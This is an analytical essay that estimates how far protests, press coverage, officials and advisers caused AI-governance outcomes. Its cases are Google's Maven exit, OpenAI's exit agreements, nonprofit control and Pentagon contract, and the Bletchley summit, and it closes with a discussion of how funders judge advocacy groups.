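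Google's withdrawal from Maven changed less than it seemed to. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, explained that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier. Google's engineers no longer built the image recognition, but the drone programme continued and Google still sold it computing power.

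Google's pledge lasted about 80 months. *Responsible AI*, the announcement that replaced it, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. Google also replaced its list of forbidden uses with a test of whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. If there is a 70% chance that Google would not have made the pledge without the protest, the protest accounts for an expected 56 months of it (0.7 × 80).

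### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox published an article by Kelsey Piper about the papers OpenAI gave to departing employees. The papers contained a non-disclosure agreement and a lifelong ban on criticising the company, and signatories could not admit that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

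One day later, on Saturday afternoon, Altman announced that the company was changing its exit documents, according to an editor's note in the updated version of *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). He wrote in the post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". By the end of the month, OpenAI had freed most former staff from the ban on criticism.

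Four days after the apology, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on it. One, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and was signed by Altman, according to Business Insider. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that other senior executives had signed such papers too. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but the documents show that the power to threaten people's equity was in the holding company's founding papers for over a year, and no senior leader removed it until a reporter began looking into it.

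The article is the obvious explanation for the reversal, but Altman wrote in the same post that the team had already been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month. He would have had a reason to write this even if it were false. Suppose the chance that he would make the claim was 0.9 if the fix was already under way and 0.4 if it was not. Starting from even odds, his claim raises the probability that the fix was already under way to only 0.69.

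If there was an earlier fix, someone inside the company may have caused it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly, left that spring and refused to sign. His refusal would have brought the clause to the attention of OpenAI's lawyers before the press reported it. Earlier complaints are much harder to find. Anyone who signed could not talk about the terms, and departing staff had little time to argue about them, so the lack of recorded objections is very weak evidence that nobody objected.

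The best test would be the exit papers of someone who left in early May 2024, because they would show whether the company had already dropped its threat to equity. Dated internal drafts would also work.

OpenAI's change to new paperwork and its release of people who had already signed also need separate estimates. Without the Vox articles, there was perhaps a 60% chance that OpenAI would have dropped the threat to equity from new paperwork by the end of 2024, because an employee had already challenged it and keeping it made recruitment harder. The chance that it would have released people who had signed years before was perhaps 10%, because it had nothing to gain from freeing critics whom nobody knew it had silenced. The press therefore deserves most of the credit for the release and less than half for the new paperwork.

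### OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business under the nonprofit's control. It spent months planning to turn that business into an independent public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. This reversed only part of the plan. The one key difference SiliconANGLE (2025) found between the old and new versions was who controlled the corporation. OpenAI still replaced its capped investor returns with ordinary shares.

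Several parties had wanted this result. Elon Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI. In April, former employees petitioned the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In the open letter "Not for Private Gain", researchers, academics and AI experts urged the same two officials to protect the nonprofit's purpose by "ensuring the nonprofit retains control", according to Lawfare.

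The attorneys general are the best explanation for OpenAI's decision. They enforce the law on charities and could have gone to court to stop the conversion. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to talks with the two offices. This statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that still needed those officials' consent would have thanked them whether or not they had caused the decision. The statement did not credit Musk, but no company would credit someone who was suing it.

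OpenAI finished its reorganisation in October 2025 after nearly a year of negotiation with the attorneys general, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The talks must therefore have begun around the end of 2024, months before the April letters, so the letters cannot have started the officials' interest. They may have strengthened it or given the officials public support.

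The rival explanation is that OpenAI conceded what mattered least to it. Investors had wanted the cap on their returns removed, and it was. *OpenAI abandons for-profit conversion, will remain under nonprofit control* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of a technology show, claims that the new plan unblocked a $30 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank. This is a weak source, but OpenAI's description of the new share structure is consistent with the claim. On this view, the attorneys general needed a concession they could announce, and formal nonprofit control was an easy one for OpenAI to offer.

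The campaigners had the same worry. In a follow-up to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain noted reports that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's directors, and argued that, by default, the new plan would create no legally enforceable duty to put the charitable mission first. The title of the commentary *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025) expresses the same doubt.

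Accounts of the final agreement differ. SFist (2026) says the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, while Fortune (2026) says Musk's claim centered on a restructuring after which the nonprofit's board "no longer had sole control". Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025 that the nonprofit would have the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, which meets the campaigners' first objection but not the one about the mission. The 2026 trial doesn't help, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the case ended before anyone weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

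Letters between OpenAI and the two offices from the winter of 2024–25 would show whether the officials demanded nonprofit control before the campaigners did. Investors' contracts from the same period would show whether they had already accepted it. Until then, these are rough estimates of how likely it is that OpenAI would have given up nonprofit control if one source of pressure had been missing:

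| Missing pressure | Chance that the nonprofit loses control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attorneys general | 75% | Nobody else had both the power and the standing to block the plan |
| Musk's lawsuit | 15% | The officials were negotiating anyway, but the suit raised the legal risk |
| The April letters | 10% | They came late, and the officials' own lawyers could make the same argument |

The estimate covers only the letters. If former employees also briefed the officials privately over the winter, advocates' combined effect could be considerably larger.

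### The Pentagon contract that OpenAI amended

OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon is better documented than most of these cases because OpenAI published parts of both versions. On Friday 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company insisted on limits covering mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and that Anthropic's assistant Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store for the first time.

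By Monday 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on new contract wording. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, while the new text bars deliberate domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had gone to a senior Pentagon official to rework the contract.

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a rival explanation, that the change only clarified what both sides already meant. But over the weekend Altman had held a public question-and-answer session to defend the deal, and OpenAI maintained that it had secured by other means the same restrictions Anthropic wanted. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) described that defence only hours before the amendment became public. Altman then told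 staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed". If the change had been a planned clarification, he would not have needed to defend the original deal or apologise for rushing it.

Without the criticism, there was perhaps a one in ten chance that OpenAI would have changed the wording that week. Anthropic also deserves some credit, because its negotiators had reportedly sought a similar guarantee, which gave critics a specific clause to ask for. Customers were leaving, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to change the wording, but in this case that was how the protest worked.

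The amendment's effect is less certain. When Axios reported the new terms, nobody had formally signed them. The text covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and legal experts questioned whether OpenAI could enforce it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the amendment a significant improvement on the surveillance issue but said it did not address autonomous weapons. Because the work is classified, outsiders may never learn whether the Pentagon did anything differently.

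### Protests that changed little

Google signed its own classified deal about two months later and kept it despite its employees' letter. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He said Google could not veto how the government used its models and had agreed to modify safety filters on request. His account is a rare public record of a failed internal effort.

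The OpenAI amendment did not set a standard for the industry. Bullock told Nolan that Google's deal lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to have, though he warned that OpenAI had published a smaller portion of its contract. The protest over Google's deal was weaker, possibly in part because many employees did not know about it, as the company had never clearly told them.

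The best-known failure is the years-long campaign by Google and Amazon employees against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which the two companies supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024, some Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices. Google fired dozens of them and kept the contract. Few of these protesters were concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, but neither were most of the Maven protesters, who used the same method.

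The Nimbus and Maven campaigns are useful to compare because they used similar tactics against the same company. The Maven campaigners needed Google only to let a contract run out, whereas the Nimbus campaigners wanted it to break one. Even in 2018, Greene insisted that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". By 2024, Google had also become better at limiting internal organising and the market for engineers had weakened, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

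### What the quick reversals share

| Case | Result | What a reversal would cost the company | Staff pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Reversed in about three months | Hoped-for revenue, but no breach of contract | Thousands of signatures, about a dozen resignations |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Reversed in a day | Almost nothing | One known refusal to sign, then leaks |
| Nonprofit control, 2025 | Partly reversed after months | Little that investors needed | Former employees only |
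| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Amended in three days | Wording that the Pentagon was willing to accept | Open letter, researchers' public criticism |
| Nimbus, from 2021 | No reversal | Breaking a signed contract | Petitions and sit-ins |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | No reversal by May | Conflict with the government | About a thousand signatures |

The quickest reversals were easy for the companies to make and concerned documents that outsiders could read. When an exit agreement or contract clause is published, critics can name the sentence they want removed, and the company can meet the demand by removing it. The risk of losing skilled staff also added pressure in 2018 and probably in both OpenAI cases, since AI companies compete hard for researchers. The nonprofit decision doesn't fit this pattern well, because it was slow and officials with legal power mattered more than employees.

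Cost is an unreliable explanation, however, because it is easy to call a concession cheap once a company has made it. Google's sales team hoped Maven would bring in $250 million a year, while Google's share of Nimbus was probably well under that. Someone predicting from expected revenue alone would have expected Google to give up Nimbus before Maven, but Google gave up Maven and kept Nimbus.

Six cases are also far too few to identify what makes protest work. The company gave ground in four of them. If a feature is present in four of the six cases purely by chance, there is a 1 in 15 chance that they are the same four, because there are 15 ways to choose four cases out of six. A researcher who tries ten unrelated features of this kind has about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match by coincidence.

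Selection bias affects these six cases too, since journalists rarely report a petition that forty people signed and managers ignored. Quiet successes are also missing, such as a clause that a company's lawyers removed because one employee complained early enough. A better sample would list every staff petition and critical exposé involving the main AI companies since 2018 before anyone looked up the outcomes. It should also include a check several years after each reversal, because a review of Maven in 2019 would have wrongly counted the weapons pledge as a lasting success.

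## A full worked case: the Bletchley summit and declaration

The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, took five months to organise, and 28 governments had to accept its declaration. By comparison, OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract in three days, with only a few people needing to agree. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who called the summit, has since explained why, and his government published several documents during the process, so there is enough evidence to apply the whole method.

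### Splitting the outcome in three

Someone who says that AI safety work "led to Bletchley" may mean any of three things:

1. The United Kingdom held a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023.
2. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed a text that names the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in the words of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
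3. Britain created the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models.

For all three, the counterfactual starts in mid-March 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. It removes the open letters, the newspaper articles and the work of safety-minded advisers, but keeps Sunak, the AI companies and other governments. Some of these remaining actors might have brought about similar results. G7 leaders agreed in May 2023 to take a shared approach to AI, and the United States set up its own safety institute at the same time as Britain.

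A government that announces a summit nearly always holds it and publishes a text. A causal account therefore needs to explain why Sunak decided to hold the summit and, for the declaration, mainly why it was worded as it was.

### The timeline

- Late March 2023: more than 1,800 people sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- Mid-April: the investor Ian Hogarth, who signed the letter, publishes an essay in the Financial Times, Hogarth (2023), *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*.
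- April: the government sets up a taskforce on advanced AI, modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) dates it to a month before the next event.
- 24 May: Sunak meets Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They issue a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).
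- 30 May: the three men are among the signatories of a one-sentence warning about extinction, the subject of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
- 7 June: on a visit to Washington, Sunak announces the summit in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
- 12 June: he says that the three companies will give Britain early or priority access to their models.
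- Summer: Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce.
- 10 August: the government picks Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat, to lead the preparations, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023).
- 24 August: it names the place and the dates.
- 1 November: the countries agree the declaration.
- 2 November: the taskforce becomes the institute.

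The timeline has a gap in the weeks when officials negotiated the declaration's wording, which is when evidence about the declaration is most needed. It also suggests that the date of the announcement was chosen simply so that the prime minister would have something to announce on his visit to the White House.

### What the wording shows

The extinction statement listed the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later the UK government, plainly paraphrasing the statement, wrote that experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". The declaration contains neither the comparison nor the word "extinction". The statement therefore shaped how the government presented the summit, but had no visible effect on the text the countries agreed.

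Hogarth's essay left even less of a trace on the summit. He wanted governments to question AI companies under oath, control access to the most advanced chips and turn the companies into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He did not propose a summit or a testing institute. He also thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments act, but the British government announced the summit without one, about eight weeks after the essay.

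Some of the declaration's wording is mild evidence that British officials with specialist help wrote the first draft. It uses specialist vocabulary when it refers to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and to safety testing "through evaluations". It also recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, an expression from the title of Britain's white paper on AI that March. The passages on bias, privacy and poorer countries' access to AI may have come from other delegations, or from officials who expected those delegations to ask for them.

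### Two accounts of one meeting

In 2026 Sunak told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the *Tools and Weapons* podcast episode "AI's Mythos Moment" that the summit came out of a "particular moment", the visit of the three company heads. He said they told him that AI was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He thought about it overnight and told his team the next day that world leaders needed a dedicated forum.

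Two people with knowledge of the meeting gave TIME a different account. They said the conversation began politely with economic opportunities, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

Both accounts have weaknesses. Sunak was speaking three years later, and he now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the company heads look responsible. TIME's sources are anonymous, and the dates in their story are a problem because the extinction statement came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) confirms. Sunak may have seen the statement early, since the three men must have signed it before its release, or the sources may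 have merged the meeting with a later conversation. Even the remark about a planned summit could be the reporter's hindsight.

The joint statement issued that day records that the group discussed dangers up to "existential threats", but not who raised them. It doesn't mention a summit, which is slight evidence that nobody had decided to hold one, though governments often save such news for later.

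In both accounts, Sunak had the idea of a summit by 25 May, before the extinction statement appeared. So its publication cannot have given him the idea, although it may have made him more confident about announcing it. He noticed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* quotes his public reply that the government was "looking very carefully at this".

### Four explanations

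| Explanation | What it claims | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Outside alarm | Letters, articles and press coverage worried Sunak | He refers to them early, and their proposals turn up in the results |
| Advisers and officials | People inside government supplied the idea or the content | Plans exist before the company heads visit, and the texts use specialists' language |
| Company heads | They persuaded him, out of real concern or because it suited them | Nothing happens before 24 May, and the results suit the companies |
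| British leadership | Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI | He chooses a stage and guests that attract attention, and would accept a bland text |

A private warning to a prime minister is inside work, so a reader who thinks the company heads were sincere can add their weight to the advisers'. The company heads have a separate row because their companies also had commercial reasons to be on good terms with governments.

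All four influences probably contributed, so to keep the explanations exclusive, each weight is the chance that an influence raised the probability of the outcome more than any other did. The starting weights for the summit are 0.35 for British leadership, 0.25 for advisers and officials, and 0.2 each for the other two. Leadership has the highest weight because the research on Washington found that a president's own support for a measure mattered far more than lobbyists' resources. British interest in governing AI also predates the alarm of 2023. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) reports that the Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, had worked with the Council of Europe on the subject since 2020.

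### Why the summit happened

Each figure between the starting weight and the result is a judgement of how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true:

| | Outside alarm | Advisers and officials | Company heads | British leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sunak says the company heads' visit led to the summit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
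| TIME's sources say he raised the risks, with a summit planned | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunak recalls nervous colleagues | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The announcement cites the extinction warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Result** | **0.23** | **0.14** | **0.17** | **0.45** |

Sunak would be most likely to credit the company heads if they had persuaded him. If he mainly wanted Britain to lead, he might still prefer to tell a story about a solemn warning in the Cabinet Room, so the probability that he would credit them in that case is put at 0.3. The TIME account is hard to reconcile with persuasion by the company heads and fits the other explanations about equally well.

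In the podcast, Sunak also said that people inside government had doubted whether they could organise a new kind of summit in six months. Those doubts would be a little surprising if the summit had been officials' idea. Because the remark comes from the same interview as his account of the visit, its row shows how likely he was to make it given that he had already described the visit.

The table omits Sunak's speeches about British leadership because a prime minister hosting a summit would say such things whatever his reasons for holding it. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) shows him making this case days after the announcement, which also advertised the size of Britain's AI industry and a new headquarters for the American company Palantir.

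Without safety efforts, there was perhaps a 60% chance that Britain would still have held some international AI summit by the end of 2023. ChatGPT was in the news, the G7 was already discussing AI, and Sunak had been interested in the technology since working in California.

### Who shaped the declaration

Officials negotiate the wording of a declaration, so advisers and officials start higher here, at 0.4:

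| | Outside alarm | Advisers and officials | Company heads | British leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| The text uses specialists' terms | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It mentions neither extinction nor a pause | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The host kept a narrow scope despite criticism | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Result** | **0.07** | **0.60** | **0.13** | **0.19** |

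The declaration doesn't mention extinction or a pause, but this is only mild evidence against the influence of outside alarm, because 28 governments would have watered down strong language wherever it came from. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* found that the government had precisely limited the summit to the most advanced general-purpose models. A week before the summit opened, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, described criticism of the event's "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". The president of the European Commission had not yet confirmed her attendance. A host who wanted only a successful event could have broadened the subject to please the critics.

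Sunak deserves more of the credit for the list of signatories. He told Smith that leaving China out would have been the easy choice, and that he discussed its invitation with President Biden and Biden's senior advisers. In *When Rishi met Elon*, Bradley quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought it took "real creativity and legwork" to get China and the United States to sign the same statement. China's role was limited, however. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments that joined AI companies on the second day to back safety tests, and China is not among them.

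Without safety efforts, a British summit would have had perhaps a 30% chance of producing a text that named catastrophic harm and had both American and Chinese support. Multiplying that by the 60% chance that a summit would have happened gives an 18% chance of such a text.

### Where the institute came from

The institute grew out of a taskforce that already had £100 million, so the question is why the taskforce began testing models. Its original job was broader. The June announcement said the taskforce would help "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", and in May the company heads had promised to work with it on using AI in public services as well as on safety.

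| | Outside alarm | Advisers and officials | Company heads | British leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The taskforce predates the May meeting, and Clifford helped design it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Hogarth becomes its chair | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The government asks for model weights, and the companies refuse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Result** | **0.14** | **0.73** | **0.03** | **0.11** |

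TIME describes Clifford as an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms and reports that he helped design the taskforce in spring 2023, so he was close to both the government and the companies. Hogarth is harder to classify. He owned a small stake in Anthropic, but he had just written in the Financial Times that the companies were running a dangerous race. If his essay got him the job, then outside pressure put him inside government, and the essay deserves part of the credit for what he did as chair.

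The dispute over model weights is the strongest evidence against crediting the company heads with the testing arrangement. TIME reports that British officials first asked for the weights themselves, which the companies considered out of the question. Officials dropped the request because tests through a chat interface were enough, and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. The two sides then compromised over whether the companies could watch. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the government's testers agreed not to enter classified information into the models. Companies that had designed the arrangement would not have needed these negotiations. The companies did limit it, though, and Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that the summit's announcement of early access to models gave few details.

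Without safety efforts, Britain would have had perhaps a one in four chance of creating a body that tested frontier models by the end of 2023. The taskforce would probably still have existed, but it might have spent its money on computers and public services instead.

### Changing two judgements

The account from TIME's anonymous sources is the weakest evidence about the summit because of the problem with its dates. A reader who gives it no weight can drop that row. The high starting weight for advisers and officials on the declaration and the institute is the most debatable of the other judgements. A reader who disagrees with it can start from the summit's weights instead.

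| | Outside alarm | Advisers and officials | Company heads | British leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, as first judged | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Summit, ignoring TIME's sources | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Declaration, as first judged | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Declaration, with the summit's starting weights | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Institute, as first judged | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
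| Institute, with the summit's starting weights | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Dropping a single source changes the leading explanation for the summit, so we can't say with confidence whether Sunak's ambition or his visitors' warning mattered more. Insider influence remains the leading explanation for both the institute and the declaration without that source, but its lead for the declaration shrinks to 0.12.

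Outside alarm could still have been important even though its weight never rises above 0.23, because the weights show only which influence was greatest. Without two months of newspaper coverage of the subject, Sunak might have paid less attention to his visitors, and the advisers might have had less freedom to choose the topic.

### The later summits as a check

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Throughout this period, safety campaigners kept working and the heads of the leading AI companies kept courting governments. If either group had mainly decided what the Bletchley declaration said, later texts should have kept roughly the same emphasis, whereas if the host had decided, the emphasis should have changed with the host.

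The summits' agenda mostly changed with the host. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where companies made their safety commitments and the declaration was for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". The French hosts called their statement one on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. Sunak told Smith that Paris felt like a change from the Bletchley agenda. India concentrated on what AI could do for health, education and farming in poorer countries.

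Two months before the Paris summit, Leicht wrote that the French government seemed to have made interfering with safety efforts a central priority. That makes it harder to argue that campaigners simply had a bad year.

Other things had also changed by the time of the Paris summit. The United States had a new administration, Vice President Vance argued at the summit that regulation would slow innovation, and opponents of safety rules had organised. Suppose, then, that the chance of seeing this pattern was 0.8 if the host mainly decided the content and 0.3 if campaigners or companies did. For the declaration, these figures raise the weight on advisers and officials from 0.60 to 0.69 and on British leadership from 0.19 to 0.22, and lower the combined weight on outside alarm and company heads to 0.09. The later summits cannot separate Sunak's influence from that of his advisers, because both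 stopped hosting at the same time.

The institute fared better than the declarations. Sunak lost the 2024 election, but the Labour government kept the institute and, according to Sunak, some of the team that had built relations with other countries. Leicht argues that such bodies succeed because companies and interest groups have little reason to fight a new institution that does not yet regulate anyone. A funder who wanted a lasting effect from 2023 would have done better to fund the people who built the institute than those who refined the declaration.

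### Which records would settle it

Most of the remaining doubt concerns a few documents that probably exist:

- Emails and briefing notes from the prime minister's office in April and May 2023. A paper proposing a summit before 24 May would refute Sunak's account of how he got the idea. If the first such paper dates from 25 May, his account becomes much more likely.
- The official note of the 24 May meeting, which should show who raised the risks.
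- The dates on which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so it may be able to say whether they had signed by 24 May.
- Successive drafts of the declaration, with each country's comments. The important draft is the earliest one containing "catastrophic", along with its writer's name. It would also show whether other countries removed stronger words, such as the "existential" of the May statement.
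- Letters about Hogarth's appointment. If officials first contacted him in the week his essay appeared, outside alarm deserves a larger share of the institute.
- The taskforce's plans from April, June and September 2023, which would show when testing became its main job and who proposed the change.

Freedom of information requests may produce the British documents, although governments often withhold papers about relations with other countries. Interviews are quicker. Clifford and Black led the preparations, so they are the obvious people to ask about the drafts, and an official from a delegation that disliked the word "catastrophic" would be the best check on their account.

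## Judging an organisation's record rather than one event

Finding out who shaped a single text, the Bletchley declaration, would take emails, drafts and interviews. A funder deciding whether to renew a group's grant has to judge several years of work, most of which left less evidence than a summit does. The failures matter as much as the successes, because the funder paid for both.

A funder judging an organisation's record mainly wants to know whether the group is good at its work and what it would do with more money, whereas a historian wants to know what caused an event. A list of wins may not show whether a group is good at its work, because a lucky group can have the same list as a skilled one.

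### Why single campaigns resist measurement

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued against judging advocates one campaign at a time in "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They compared two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades, failed badly in the early 1990s and won in 2010. Supporters of a cap on greenhouse gas emissions had more than a decade of work behind them, an Oscar-winning film and the backing of large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

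Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly "dumb luck". Meng and Rode's estimates are consistent with that. They put the climate bill's chance of becoming law at 42% after lobbying by both sides, and a bill with those odds often fails even when its supporters campaign well.

A political cause can also make no progress for decades and then advance within months, so a funder cannot tell from one quiet year whether a campaign is failing. Early victories can mislead too. A win on a state ballot may depend on conditions found only in that state, and a small reform may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem. It can also alert opponents, who learn from each fight. Tactics can stop working once they become common, as flooding Congress with phone calls did.

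In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. The advocate has to have a bullet ready, but whether it fires is mostly chance. He added that a group with a terrible strategy may still pass a bill, and that people almost always read too much into political success.

Equally skilled groups can have very different records by chance. Suppose many such groups each run ten campaigns, and every campaign has a 20% chance of success. About one group in nine will win nothing, and about one in eight will win four or more. A funder who judged the groups by these records would see large differences in skill where there were none.

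### Judging the advocate

Teles and Schmitt concluded that funders should spread their money over many bets and judge the whole set over the longest period they can, including whether victories last. They also concluded that funders should evaluate organisations more than campaigns. Teles and Schmitt most valued "strategic capacity", an organisation's ability to notice political changes, understand its opponents and adapt. Its plan matters less, because events will probably make the plan outdated.

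To judge an organisation's record, Teles and Schmitt wanted grant officers to follow the politics closely and read their grantees' work, as many conservative foundations had done, instead of asking for reports full of figures. The officers should also learn from people in the field whom they trust and policymakers take seriously. Teles and Schmitt thought that reputation was probably the most important evidence and the hardest to get. Competitors judge each other too harshly and friends too kindly, and advocates describe their problems only to people they trust. The evaluator therefore has to learn which informants to discount, as an intelligence analyst does.

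Their own evidence was thin. Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admired the argument but noted that it rested on experience, with little data and few citations. Their claim that events had vindicated the conservative foundations "many times over" is the kind of success story they warn about, because they did not look for foundations that worked the same way and achieved little.

An evaluator replied in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the profession had more to offer than randomised trials. For example, evaluators help clients write down how they expect change to happen, then go back to find out which assumption was wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, also published there, described a framework that rates a project on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing. The framework is meant to support expert judgement when a funder chooses between projects, so it helps more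 with predicting success than with explaining it.

A funder can also test its own judgement by making forecasts. Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* explains that its researchers attach probabilities to their predictions and later check whether events they gave a 50% chance happened about half the time. It also notes that a campaign with a 1% chance of success has a thousand times the expected value of one with a 0.001% chance. Checking forecasts against outcomes cannot easily test that distinction, however, because a group that runs ten campaigns, each with a 1% chance, will lose all of them about 90% of the time. Its record will then usually look the same as that of a group with no chance.

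### The record of policy philanthropy

Before a funder judges one group, it would help to know how often money spent on influencing policy has worked. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, examined this in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, when the organisation was still a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He asked whether philanthropists could claim credit for any major policy change, and whether they had succeeded often enough to justify the cost. He counted any effect on policy as success, whether or not the policy was good.

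Most of the large claims he found concerned slow, diffuse work. They included health care reform, restrictions on the death penalty, the end of the ban on openly gay soldiers in the US military, and the influence of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. He also found smaller, quicker cases, such as lawsuits to make states spend more on schools and online campaigns against an internet anti-piracy bill.

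The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's tobacco programme has the clearest figures. It began in 1991 and cost about $700 million. The foundation funded research, young researchers and a national campaign group, and indirectly supported lobbying in the states. Its evaluation credited the programme with 5.3 to 14.2 million fewer smokers, or about $50 to $130 each. Karnofsky used 10 million, or $70 each, and stressed that nobody on his team had checked the figures. Smoking rates and tobacco policy showed little progress until after 1996, so a funder who judged the programme after four years would probably have called it a failure.

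Karnofsky found none of these claims easy to assess, and the largest were the hardest. He asked several people, including Teles, Schmitt and Frank Baumgartner, who led the study of lobbying in Washington, whether anyone had examined a large number of philanthropic attempts to change policy. Apparently nobody had. His list came from claimed successes, so it could not show how often such efforts failed. He suggested cataloguing the policy work of a representative set of foundations to fix this, but thought useful estimates might take a long time.

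He was still optimistic, because money seemed to go further in policy than elsewhere. Americans spent about $3 billion a year on lobbying, a tenth of what the National Institutes of Health spent on research. A philanthropist with $1 billion a year could outspend the 18 largest American think tanks combined. He acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair. It shows that becoming a large player in policy takes relatively little money, but Baumgartner and colleagues found that having more resources than the other side was a poor predictor of winning.

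### Four ways to check a group's account

Evaluators can use several methods to test a group's account of its influence. None measures influence directly, but they have different weaknesses, so using two together is better than relying on one.

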